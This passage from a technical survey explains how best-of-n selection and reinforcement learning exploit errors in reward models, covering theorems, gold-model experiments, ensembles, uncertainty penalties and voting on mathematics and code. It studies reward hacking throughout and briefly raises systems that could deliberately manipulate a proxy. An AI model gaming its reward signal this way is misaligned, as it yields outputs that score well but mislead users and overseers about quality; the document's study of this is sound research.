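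They show that unbiased errors aren't enough. In their example, quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores candidates without error if their quality is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre candidates in between, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The average error is zero at every level of quality, and neither quality nor error has a heavy-tailed distribution.

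The highest scores go to mediocre candidates. An accurate score of 6 requires a candidate with quality 6, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. A mediocre candidate needs an error of between 5 and 7 to get the same score, which is far more common. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality above the threshold returns to 0 in the limit. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1 instead, but average quality still stays bounded. It falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.32 at a threshold of 4, then slowly rises towards 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold. With independent errors, average quality would grow without limit.

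A reward model's average accuracy therefore does not predict the results of selecting by its scores. Two models with equally large errors can produce different results if one makes its errors on mediocre outputs and the other spreads them evenly across all outputs.

### Up, down, or both

Khalaf and colleagues make no assumption about how errors arise. They replace each proxy score with its percentile, u, and examine how true quality varies with u. The winner's expected true quality is then an average of true quality across percentiles, weighted by the factor n × u^(n−1) from the KL calculation. As n grows, the weight moves towards the highest percentiles.

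Khalaf and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that, for best-of-n and some related methods, expected true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises as selection strengthens. They identify which pattern applies by whether true quality rises or falls with the score at each end of the score's range.

| Pattern | True quality as n grows | Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores |
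|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Rises or is flat | Rises or is flat |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Falls or is flat | Falls or is flat |

The theorem describes the shape a decline can take if one occurs. It does not imply that a decline must occur, despite its name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Monotonic improvement is one of the four patterns, and the normal model with independent errors is an example.

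Even that claim is too broad as stated. Khalaf and colleagues allow any bounded true quality, but a simple case breaks the rule. Suppose an output is right if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. This could describe a reward model that overrates polished but mistaken answers and still puts a few excellent ones above them. The chance that the winner is right is

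0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

The figure is 40% for one candidate, rises to 61% for three, drops to 5% for 45, and climbs back to 63% for 1,000, so there are two turning points. The proof relies on a theorem about how often an average can change sign. That theorem requires the averaged function to stay the same as n changes, but the function in the proof contains n.

The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true quality has at most one turning point along the scale of proxy scores, for example if it rises up to some score and then falls. This assumption is plausible for many reward models, but somebody would have to check it.

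The condition at the top of the scale is also more reliable than the one at the bottom. For very large n, the winner comes from the top of the ranking, so the direction of true quality there determines whether average quality is rising or falling. The lowest scores matter much less, because n starts at one, and a single candidate can come from anywhere in the ranking. Suppose true quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores and then declines steadily to 0 at the top. The table's label for this case is "rises, then falls", but average quality drops immediately, from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.37 with two.

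Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, however hard anyone optimizes it. They prove that almost no proxy meets this standard if policies may choose actions at random. A proxy that isn't constant meets it only if it ranks all such policies exactly as the true reward does.

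Even when a proxy ranks every output correctly, raising its average score can lower average true quality. Suppose three outputs have true qualities 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores 0, 2 and 3. A policy that returns the best or the worst output with equal probability averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching to the middle output every time raises the proxy score to 2 but lowers true quality to 1. Best-of-n never makes that switch, because drawing more candidates only shifts probability toward higher-ranked outputs.

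### Choosing more cautiously

If quality rises and then falls as candidates are added, the simplest remedy is to stop adding them at the peak. Suppose a candidate's true quality equals its score's percentile up to 0.95, but the reward model is completely wrong about the top 5%, where true quality is 0. The highest-scoring of n candidates then has an average quality of n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1). This average rises from 0.45 for one candidate to 0.62 for four, then falls to 0.52 for ten and 0.07 for 50.

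Khalaf and colleagues call choosing a more cautious setting "hedging", and their algorithm HedgeTune finds that setting automatically. It takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which the derivative of average true quality is zero. In this example the solution is 3.9, which rounds to four.

Soft best-of-n keeps the pool large but doesn't always return the top candidate. It picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The four list functions from earlier have scores 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the top two are copies of "largest element". With λ = 1, the user receives "largest element" 88% of the time, "first element" 10% and "length" 2%. With λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

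Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the proxy score equal to the true score except in a top slice, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once the pool reached roughly 50 candidates. They built the flaw into the scores, so the test confirms the calculation but doesn't measure how often real reward models have it.

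They also propose setting the number of candidates to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, this comes within 0.007 nats of the policy that earns the same average score with the smallest possible KL divergence. Training with a KL penalty aims at that policy, so the method can be used to estimate the effects of such training with little compute.

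Calibrating any of these settings requires true scores at least once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use, or from a language model acting as a judge. Any errors in those scores then carry over into the calibration. Calibration also needs enough labelled outputs with high scores. The winner of 100 candidates usually comes from the top few per cent of scores, and in a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs only about ten lie in the top 1%. A large calibration set may therefore contain very few of the outputs that determine where quality starts to fall.

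The best n can also vary between requests, so an n chosen for the average request may be too small when the reward model is accurate and too large when it isn't.

### How often the generator produces good answers

Stopping early can leave a pool with no good answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by asking how far the expected true quality of best-of-n falls short of that of an ideal policy that produces good answers.

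The shortfall depends on the reward model's squared error, ε², averaged over the generator's ordinary outputs, and on coverage, a measure of whether the generator produces good answers often enough. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C, which is larger when coverage is worse. C is the ratio of an output's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the generator, averaged over the ideal policy's outputs. If 2% of the generator's answers are correct, and the ideal policy returns only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator, every ratio is 50, so C is 50.

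Their guarantee for best-of-n has two parts. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is at most

C/n + √(n × ε²).

The C/n term is the loss from missing good answers, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The other term is the loss from the reward model's errors. Selection makes no output more than n times as likely, so the winner's average squared error is at most n times ε², and its average error is at most √n · ε.

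A reward model with a low average error can still often choose bad outputs. Suppose it scores outputs from 0 to 1 and is exactly right, except that it gives the top score to one worthless output in 400. Its average squared error is only 0.0025, but when it chooses among 400 candidates, it picks a worthless one 63% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for some combinations of generator and reward model, best-of-n has a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best n, while a better method can achieve one proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, a tenfold difference before constants. This happens because best-of-n needs a large n to find good answers but a small n to limit the damage from the reward model's errors, and in these cases no single n does both.

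Their remedy is pessimism, which means distrusting high scores for outputs the generator rarely produces. The algorithm has a setting β that controls its caution and works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find a cutoff such that the candidates' excesses over it, divided by β, average 1. A candidate below the cutoff has an excess of zero.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its excess. Return the first one accepted.

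Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is 0.4, so the excesses are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The algorithm picks the top candidate about 62% of the time, the next two 25% and 12%, and the last one never. With β = 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.7 and the algorithm always picks the top candidate.

No output's probability rises by more than a factor set mainly by β, however large the pool of n candidates. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the shortfall is proportional to √(C × ε²), and that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Adding candidates can't push the result below the guaranteed level.

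Choosing the right β requires knowing both C and ε, and in practice nobody knows either exactly. The algorithm replaces one setting that users must tune with another, though the harm from a badly chosen β doesn't grow with the pool.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, pessimism had only a small advantage over best-of-n. They generated candidates with the language model Phi-3-Mini and tested four reward models on three sets of questions, including Cobbe and colleagues' arithmetic problems. With 8,192 candidates, pessimism had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The clearest difference came from the smallest reward model on the arithmetic problems, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model on the same problems, best-of-n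 gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. The comparison was also tilted towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but not the best n.

The paper's own theory offers a possible explanation. Best-of-n comes close to the best possible guarantee if the generator covers every good answer about equally well, not just on average. When answers are either right or wrong, as in these tests, the two kinds of coverage coincide. A well-tuned best-of-n may therefore be good enough for many tasks where a checker could determine whether an answer is right. Pessimism should help more on tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees, but these tests didn't cover such tasks in depth.

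### If the aim is to win comparisons

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal, which came from an earlier analysis that Block also worked on. They point out that people rarely observe true quality as a number and usually have only comparisons between pairs of outputs. Sriraman and Block therefore replace expected quality with the win rate, the probability that the selected output is truly better than a fresh sample from the generator, counting ties as half.

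They also measure the reward model's errors differently, by how often it puts two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error but not the winner, so squared error is an awkward measure for a method that uses only the ranking.

With these changes, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, because a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is. Suppose a generator's ordinary answers have qualities between 0 and 1, but one answer in 1,000 has a quality of 100. Always returning the best ordinary answer wins 99.9% of comparisons. Always returning the exceptional one, which is 100 times better, wins 99.95%. The cases where best-of-n performs badly on expected quality involve rare outputs like this, which barely affect the win rate.

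The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on the use. If an answer is either right or wrong, expected quality and win rate are equivalent, and best-of-n does well on both. If one excellent research idea is worth more than many decent ones, the win rate is a poor objective. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model with a small ordering error can still cause a large loss in expected quality.

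Hacking can still happen under the new objective. Their guarantee contains a term that grows in proportion to the number of candidates, n, times the ordering error, so a large enough pool still makes the guarantee worthless. They propose a simple variant that sets M in advance, draws n candidates, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of these at random. With M = 20, it picks from the 50 highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, or the 500 highest-scoring of 10,000.

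No output can then become much more than M times as likely as it was before selection, however large the pool. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a wrong answer that always gets the highest score. Best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. The variant with M = 20 returns one about 2% of the time, even with 10,000 candidates. They also prove that Huang and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm can do far worse than this variant when the objective is win rate.

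The variant excludes high-scoring good answers as effectively as bad ones. If the one output in 1,000 with the highest score is instead the only correct one, best-of-1,000 selects it 63% of the time and the variant still only 2%. The scores alone can't distinguish the two situations, so choosing M requires some outside knowledge of whether the outputs the reward model scores highest are unusually good or badly overrated.

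## Experiments that use a second reward model as the true judge

To find the number of candidates at which selection starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of outputs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. That is 12.5 million answers, too many to pay people to read. Experiments of this kind replace the human judges with a second reward model, called the gold model, which is usually much larger than the one being tested.

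### A model in place of the labellers

The design has four steps:

1. The generator writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
2. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these verdicts.
3. The generator writes n new answers to each test prompt, and the proxy picks one.
4. The gold model scores the chosen answer, and this score counts as its true quality.

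The researchers have both scores for every answer, so they can follow true quality as n grows.

Researchers can use one large pool of answers to estimate best-of-n results for every smaller n. Suppose the pool contains four answers, and the system draws two and picks the one with the higher proxy score. Of the six possible pairs, the answer with the highest proxy score is picked in three, the second in two and the third in one. Weighting their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives the average gold score of the picked answer. The estimate becomes less reliable as n approaches the size of the pool, because a few top answers then determine it.

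### A curve that rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard example. Its gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. All were versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers kept 10% of these for validation.

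As n grew, the average gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with a formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

R is the gain in gold score over a single sample. The constants α and β differ between proxies, and the researchers fitted them to the data. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gain at this peak is α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

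A small change in β can greatly change the best number of candidates, because that number grows exponentially with KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 candidates. The gain there is 1.0, and it falls to 0.66 with 60,000 candidates. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

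The formula summarises measurements and doesn't follow from a theory. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the winner's curse, but this effect alone can't make quality fall. They expect the decline to come mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

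The smooth curve is an average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the candidate with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado. That answer had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies led to better gold scores. α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a given size.

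More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the result substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of generator, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same, so the larger generator did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues warn that these trends may break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

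Gao and colleagues also trained the generator against the proxy with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and fell, but followed a different formula, d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that works for best-of-n is a poor guide to how long one can safely train. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

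### How much selection the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In this model, the true qualities of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The training data consist of M comparisons between answers. A selection method may move the distribution of outputs by at most K nats. Its average gain over the generator is then at most

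σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit is the smaller of the two quantities in the braces, and each has its own proof. For the KL budget, K, a standard inequality implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so a method can at most find the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows only as the square root of log(2pM).

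Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. The formula for the achievable gain is then the same as for the limit, with p√(2M) in place of 2pM. For large datasets and budgets, the limit and the achievable gain differ by a factor of at most about √2.

Extra labels therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns. If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the data limit by 45%, from 2.9 to 4.2.

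Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, this means the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

This is a very loose practical rule because a modest uncertainty in K becomes a huge uncertainty in n, and p is also unknown in practice. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the upper limit stops rising at about 16,000 candidates, while the gain guaranteed by the construction stops rising at about 20.

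The theorem also doesn't show that quality falls once the budget is too large. In the construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true quality given the comparisons, and selecting harder on such an estimate never lowers average quality. The declines in experiments must come from errors that a trained network makes but this ideal proxy doesn't.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across the different numbers of candidate answers.

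For the smallest proxy, growth with √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results rule out these two faster rates, but ln M did almost as well as √(ln M), at 99.0%, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) only for the larger proxies, trained on error-free labels.

Adding label noise that changed about a third of the verdicts made the fit somewhat worse, between 94.7% and 96.3%. Replacing best-of-n with a form of soft selection produced the same pattern.

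The experiment always added comparisons by adding prompts, with 600 comparisons covering two prompts and 300,000 covering all 1,000. The results therefore measure the benefit of labelling new prompts, and labelling more pairs for the same prompts might help less. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice about how hard to select.

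### Several reward models instead of one

If one reward model overrates an answer by chance, others may not. An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 9, 2 and 2 and answer B scores of 4, 4 and 4. Answer A has the higher average, 4.3 against 4, but only because one model gave it a 9. A worst-case rule uses the lowest score for each answer and picks B. Another rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models from the average. With a penalty of 0.1 times the variance, it also picks B.

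Coste and colleagues tested these rules against a gold model. With either cautious rule, they saw no overoptimization in best-of-n, even with 12,500 candidates. Plain averaging led to overoptimization when 25% of the training labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute needed by using a single model with three output layers. This model also did better than an ordinary proxy in training.

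An ensemble helps less if its members make the same mistakes. Eisenstein et al. (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed of the final training stage. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit with a standard formula. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

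σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505σ². No number of such judges does better than two independent ones. Disagreement among the judges is also not a reliable sign that an answer is overrated, because judges who all overrate it by the same amount agree about it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the proxy reward carry over to the gold reward if the two are close on the generator's ordinary outputs. It uses this result to explain why averaging several reward models helps. But averaging brings the proxy closer to the gold reward only by cancelling errors that differ between the models.

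Ensemble members from different model families can still share weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a generator to satisfy four language models, including the generator itself and models from three other developers. Accuracy on Cobbe and colleagues' arithmetic problems improved at first, but with further training it fell while the ensemble's average reward kept rising.

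### Errors that the gold model hides

The researchers could detect this last failure because arithmetic problems have known answers. When a gold model defines true quality, the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. If both models overrate confident answers, best-of-n will choose more of them, and the gold score will rise as if the answers had improved. The proxy is likely to share the gold model's bias because it was trained on the gold model's labels. So although a falling gold score is evidence that selection has exploited the proxy, a rising one is weak evidence that people would like the answers better.

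In the sponge riddle, for example, the winning answer among 30,000 candidates was a pothole, described as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so by the experiment's standard, 30,000 candidates produced a better answer than ten did.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error of this kind from the judges' scores alone. If an answer's true quality were two points lower and every judge's error were two points higher, all the scores would stay the same. The same scores therefore fit a good answer as well as one that every judge overrates.

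Adding a stronger judge and treating it as the truth doesn't solve the problem, because if its errors are independent of the other judges' errors, they look like an error that all the other judges share, and the ensemble appears worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They recommend judges that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate model, rather than two closely related language models.

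Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Using human judges would not remove this mismatch entirely, since people share some of the models' biases. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies relied on gold models because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to give a numerical score during training. It instead compares answers from different stages of training in pairs and converts the win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. This method needs no gold score, but the accuracy of the ratings depends on the pairwise judgments.

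### Outcomes in a robot simulator

Robot control offers a more independent test because a simulator records whether the robot finished its task and whether it broke a safety constraint. In their study of deliberately flawed verifiers, described earlier, Khattar and colleagues recorded these outcomes as well as the score from an error-free version of the verifier. That score serves as a gold model, and the outcomes provide a check on it.

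In some cases, the error-free score agreed with the task's outcome. In a task of placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from five to 75 raised the flawed score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their error-free score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished the task when the flawed verifier chose its movements, but always finished it when the error-free verifier did.

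Even with an error-free verifier choosing among 75 candidates, the robot broke a constraint in 4.5% of episodes. The score covered only the next five control steps and added progress to safety, so a large gain in progress could outweigh a predicted violation. In a study that defined quality by this error-free score, every one of those choices would have counted as the best available.

Soft best-of-n, which selects less strictly, helped in some settings. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when the arm responded too strongly. Both results are slightly above the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-n achieved with the error-free verifier, but the differences are within sampling error. Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness and none was best in every setting, so a user who had to choose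 one in advance might gain less.

With refitted weights on safety and progress, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% for the arm that responded too strongly but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% for the arm that responded too weakly.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If proxies fail mainly on answers unlike their training data, a system could lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. The "caution" method in *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a second, smaller network, the predictor. As a reward model processes an answer, it produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers. The predictor learns to reproduce the numbers from one layer, using the generator's own answers to ordinary training prompts. It tends to make larger errors on answers unlike these, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system picks the candidate with the highest value of

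reward score − λ × squared prediction error,

where λ controls the strength of the penalty.

These results don't depend on a gold model because the researchers tested the method on problems with known answers. They trained the predictor only on the arithmetic problems, so the other two sets test it on unfamiliar prompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n and then with 512 candidates.

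| Score used for selection | Arithmetic | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On the arithmetic problems, the combination removed most of the decline and improved the best result, with λ values of 0.6 and 0.8 both working well. On the two harder sets, the system did better when it ignored the reward model. The method therefore depends on choosing λ well, and the best value depends on how reliable the reward model is for the task.

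The larger versions of the predictor reproduced the reward model's scores with about half the error of the smaller ones but chose fewer correct answers, apparently because they also worked well on unfamiliar text.

The penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar solutions, whether or not they are correct. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also lacked the required format for the final answer, which probably contributed to its unfamiliarity. The penalty might therefore miss a wrong answer in the usual format or demote a correct answer reached by an unusual method.

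### A warning sign among the top scores

Researchers can also test a reward model for this weakness before using it. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a test they call tail calibration. They take outputs that a checker has marked right or wrong and compare the accuracy of the highest-scoring ones with the overall accuracy. If 40% of all outputs are correct but only 33% of those in the top eighth by score are, the difference is −7 percentage points, which is a reason not to select from a large pool. Like best-of-n, the test depends only on how the reward model ranks the outputs.

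They also prove that, as n grows, average quality can switch between rising and falling no more times than true quality does as the proxy score increases. This holds without the restriction that Khalaf and colleagues needed for their four patterns.

Gui and colleagues applied the check to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Six of the 65 combinations gave a negative result, all on the same task, writing short Python programs. With one of these six reward models, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower with 32. With three others, accuracy was highest with a single candidate, so any selection lowered it. One of those three lost 7.6 points despite having 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

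To test whether the warning was useful, they calculated it on half the data. If the result was negative, they used that same half to choose a limit on n, the number of candidates, and then measured the limit's effect on the other half. In the six combinations with negative results, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates, and soft best-of-n raised it by as much.

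Tail calibration was not clearly better at predicting where a limit would help than ranking accuracy, a simpler measure of how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, tail calibration scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy scored 0.972. A limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests, too few to separate the two measures. Unlike ranking accuracy, tail calibration also indicates which values of n are risky.

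A good result applies only to pools up to the size tested. Suppose a reward model works well except that the top 0.1% of its scores go to wrong programs. Such a program would win about 3% of the time with 32 candidates, so the error could easily go unnoticed, but it would win 63% of the time with 1,000.

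## Experiments on mathematics and code with known answers

A language model can write hundreds of solutions to a mathematics problem or a programming task. Researchers can then grade each solution against the known answer, or with tests not used in the selection, so they don't need a gold model. This lets them compare several ways of choosing from the same pool, including a learned verifier, a vote among the candidates, tests, and combinations of these.

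### What running a program adds

A reward model that reads a program can only predict what the program will do. Running the program shows what it does on the inputs tried. *From Words to Code* (Khatry, Deep and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Power Query, a Microsoft tool for handling business data. A user wanted to remove the last character from every entry in a column. A language model wrote 25 candidate programs, and the right one was tenth on its list.

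The system sorted the candidates by the average probability that the model had assigned to their text, which moved the right program up to fifth place. It then ran all the candidates on the user's table. The program in first place called a function with too few arguments and stopped with an error, so the system discarded it. Two others kept only the last character instead of removing it. Their outputs were identical, so the system moved one of them down the list, which left the right program in third place. Finally, the language model predicted the finished table without writing a program. The right program's output matched this prediction, so the system moved that program to the top.

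The error and the matching outputs could be seen only once the programs ran. The last step is less reliable because it depends on a prediction that could be wrong. Across three programming languages, the method improved the accuracy of the first choice by up to 45%.

A program that doesn't depend on chance or a changing environment also gives the same result every time it runs on the same test, while a language model that judges the program twice may give different verdicts. Getting new information from running the program therefore requires new inputs, but the correct output for a new input is usually unknown. If two candidates give different outputs for it, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

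### Choosing the largest group

When candidate programs give different outputs for the same input, a system can group them by their outputs and pick one from the largest group. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and provides one example, in which [4,1,3] gives 3. A language model writes ten candidates, and the system runs them on the example and on two new inputs.

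| Number of candidates | What the program does | [4,1,3] | [5,5,2] | [2,6,8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Removes repeats, sorts, takes the second | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Sorts, takes the second | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | Takes the last element | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | Looks past the end of the list | error | error | error |

The system drops the program that fails and returns one program from the group of five, without needing the correct outputs for the new inputs. The grouping does depend on which inputs are used. Without [2,6,8], the program that takes the last element would have joined the largest group, and without [5,5,2], the first two groups would have merged.

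The method fails if the user wanted a tie for first place to count, so that [5,5,2] gives 5. The group of three is then right, and the group of five is larger only because the model writes that version more often. Adding candidates makes this worse. If 40% of a model's candidates are right and the other 60% share one mistake, the right group wins 40% of the time with one candidate, 25% with 11 and about 2% with 101. Voting works much better when mistakes are scattered, because three right programs beat seven wrong ones if each wrong program fails differently.

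AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, selected from a large number of candidate programs. It discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, ran the rest on new inputs, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted programs from the largest groups first.

Khatry and colleagues instead used groups to show the user programs that behave differently. Their system presents a shortlist of up to three programs, drawn from different groups. When the request is for the second-largest number, such a list would contain a right program under either reading of the request, but the user would have to recognise it.

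### Votes and verifiers on arithmetic problems

In mathematics, majority voting groups candidate solutions by their final answer and picks the largest group. A learned verifier can do better, because it may recognise a right answer that few candidates reach.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to choose among candidate answers to school arithmetic problems. With 100 candidates per problem, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a single answer from a model of 175 billion. The verifier didn't help when there was little training data. Training the generator for longer improved its single answers but made its answers too alike, which reduced the chance that 100 of them included a right one. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped training it after two passes through the data.

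Accuracy fell beyond 400 candidates, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to solutions that fool the verifier. They improved the results by combining both methods, ranking the solutions with the verifier and then taking a vote among the top few. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates and about the top 30 of 3,200. With voting, a single overrated solution can't decide the answer unless others near the top agree with it.

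*V-STaR* (2024) compared a verifier with majority voting on the same arithmetic problems. The verifier was far more accurate with up to 64 candidates, but its lead began to shrink slightly with more. The researchers trained their best verifier with a method developed for learning from preferences. An ordinary verifier, trained on the same data to predict correctness, stopped being effective beyond four candidates.

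### Having a right answer and picking it

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is right, and it limits what any selection method can achieve. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem and found that coverage kept growing long after selection had stopped improving. Iyengar reanalysed their samples in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). On 128 competition mathematics problems, a small Llama model's candidates reached 98% coverage, while majority voting stayed near 43% accuracy.

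Average accuracy is also a poor guide to coverage. The Llama model solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give coverage of 96%. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. On those, the right answer might appear among thousands of candidates, but it would seldom win a vote.

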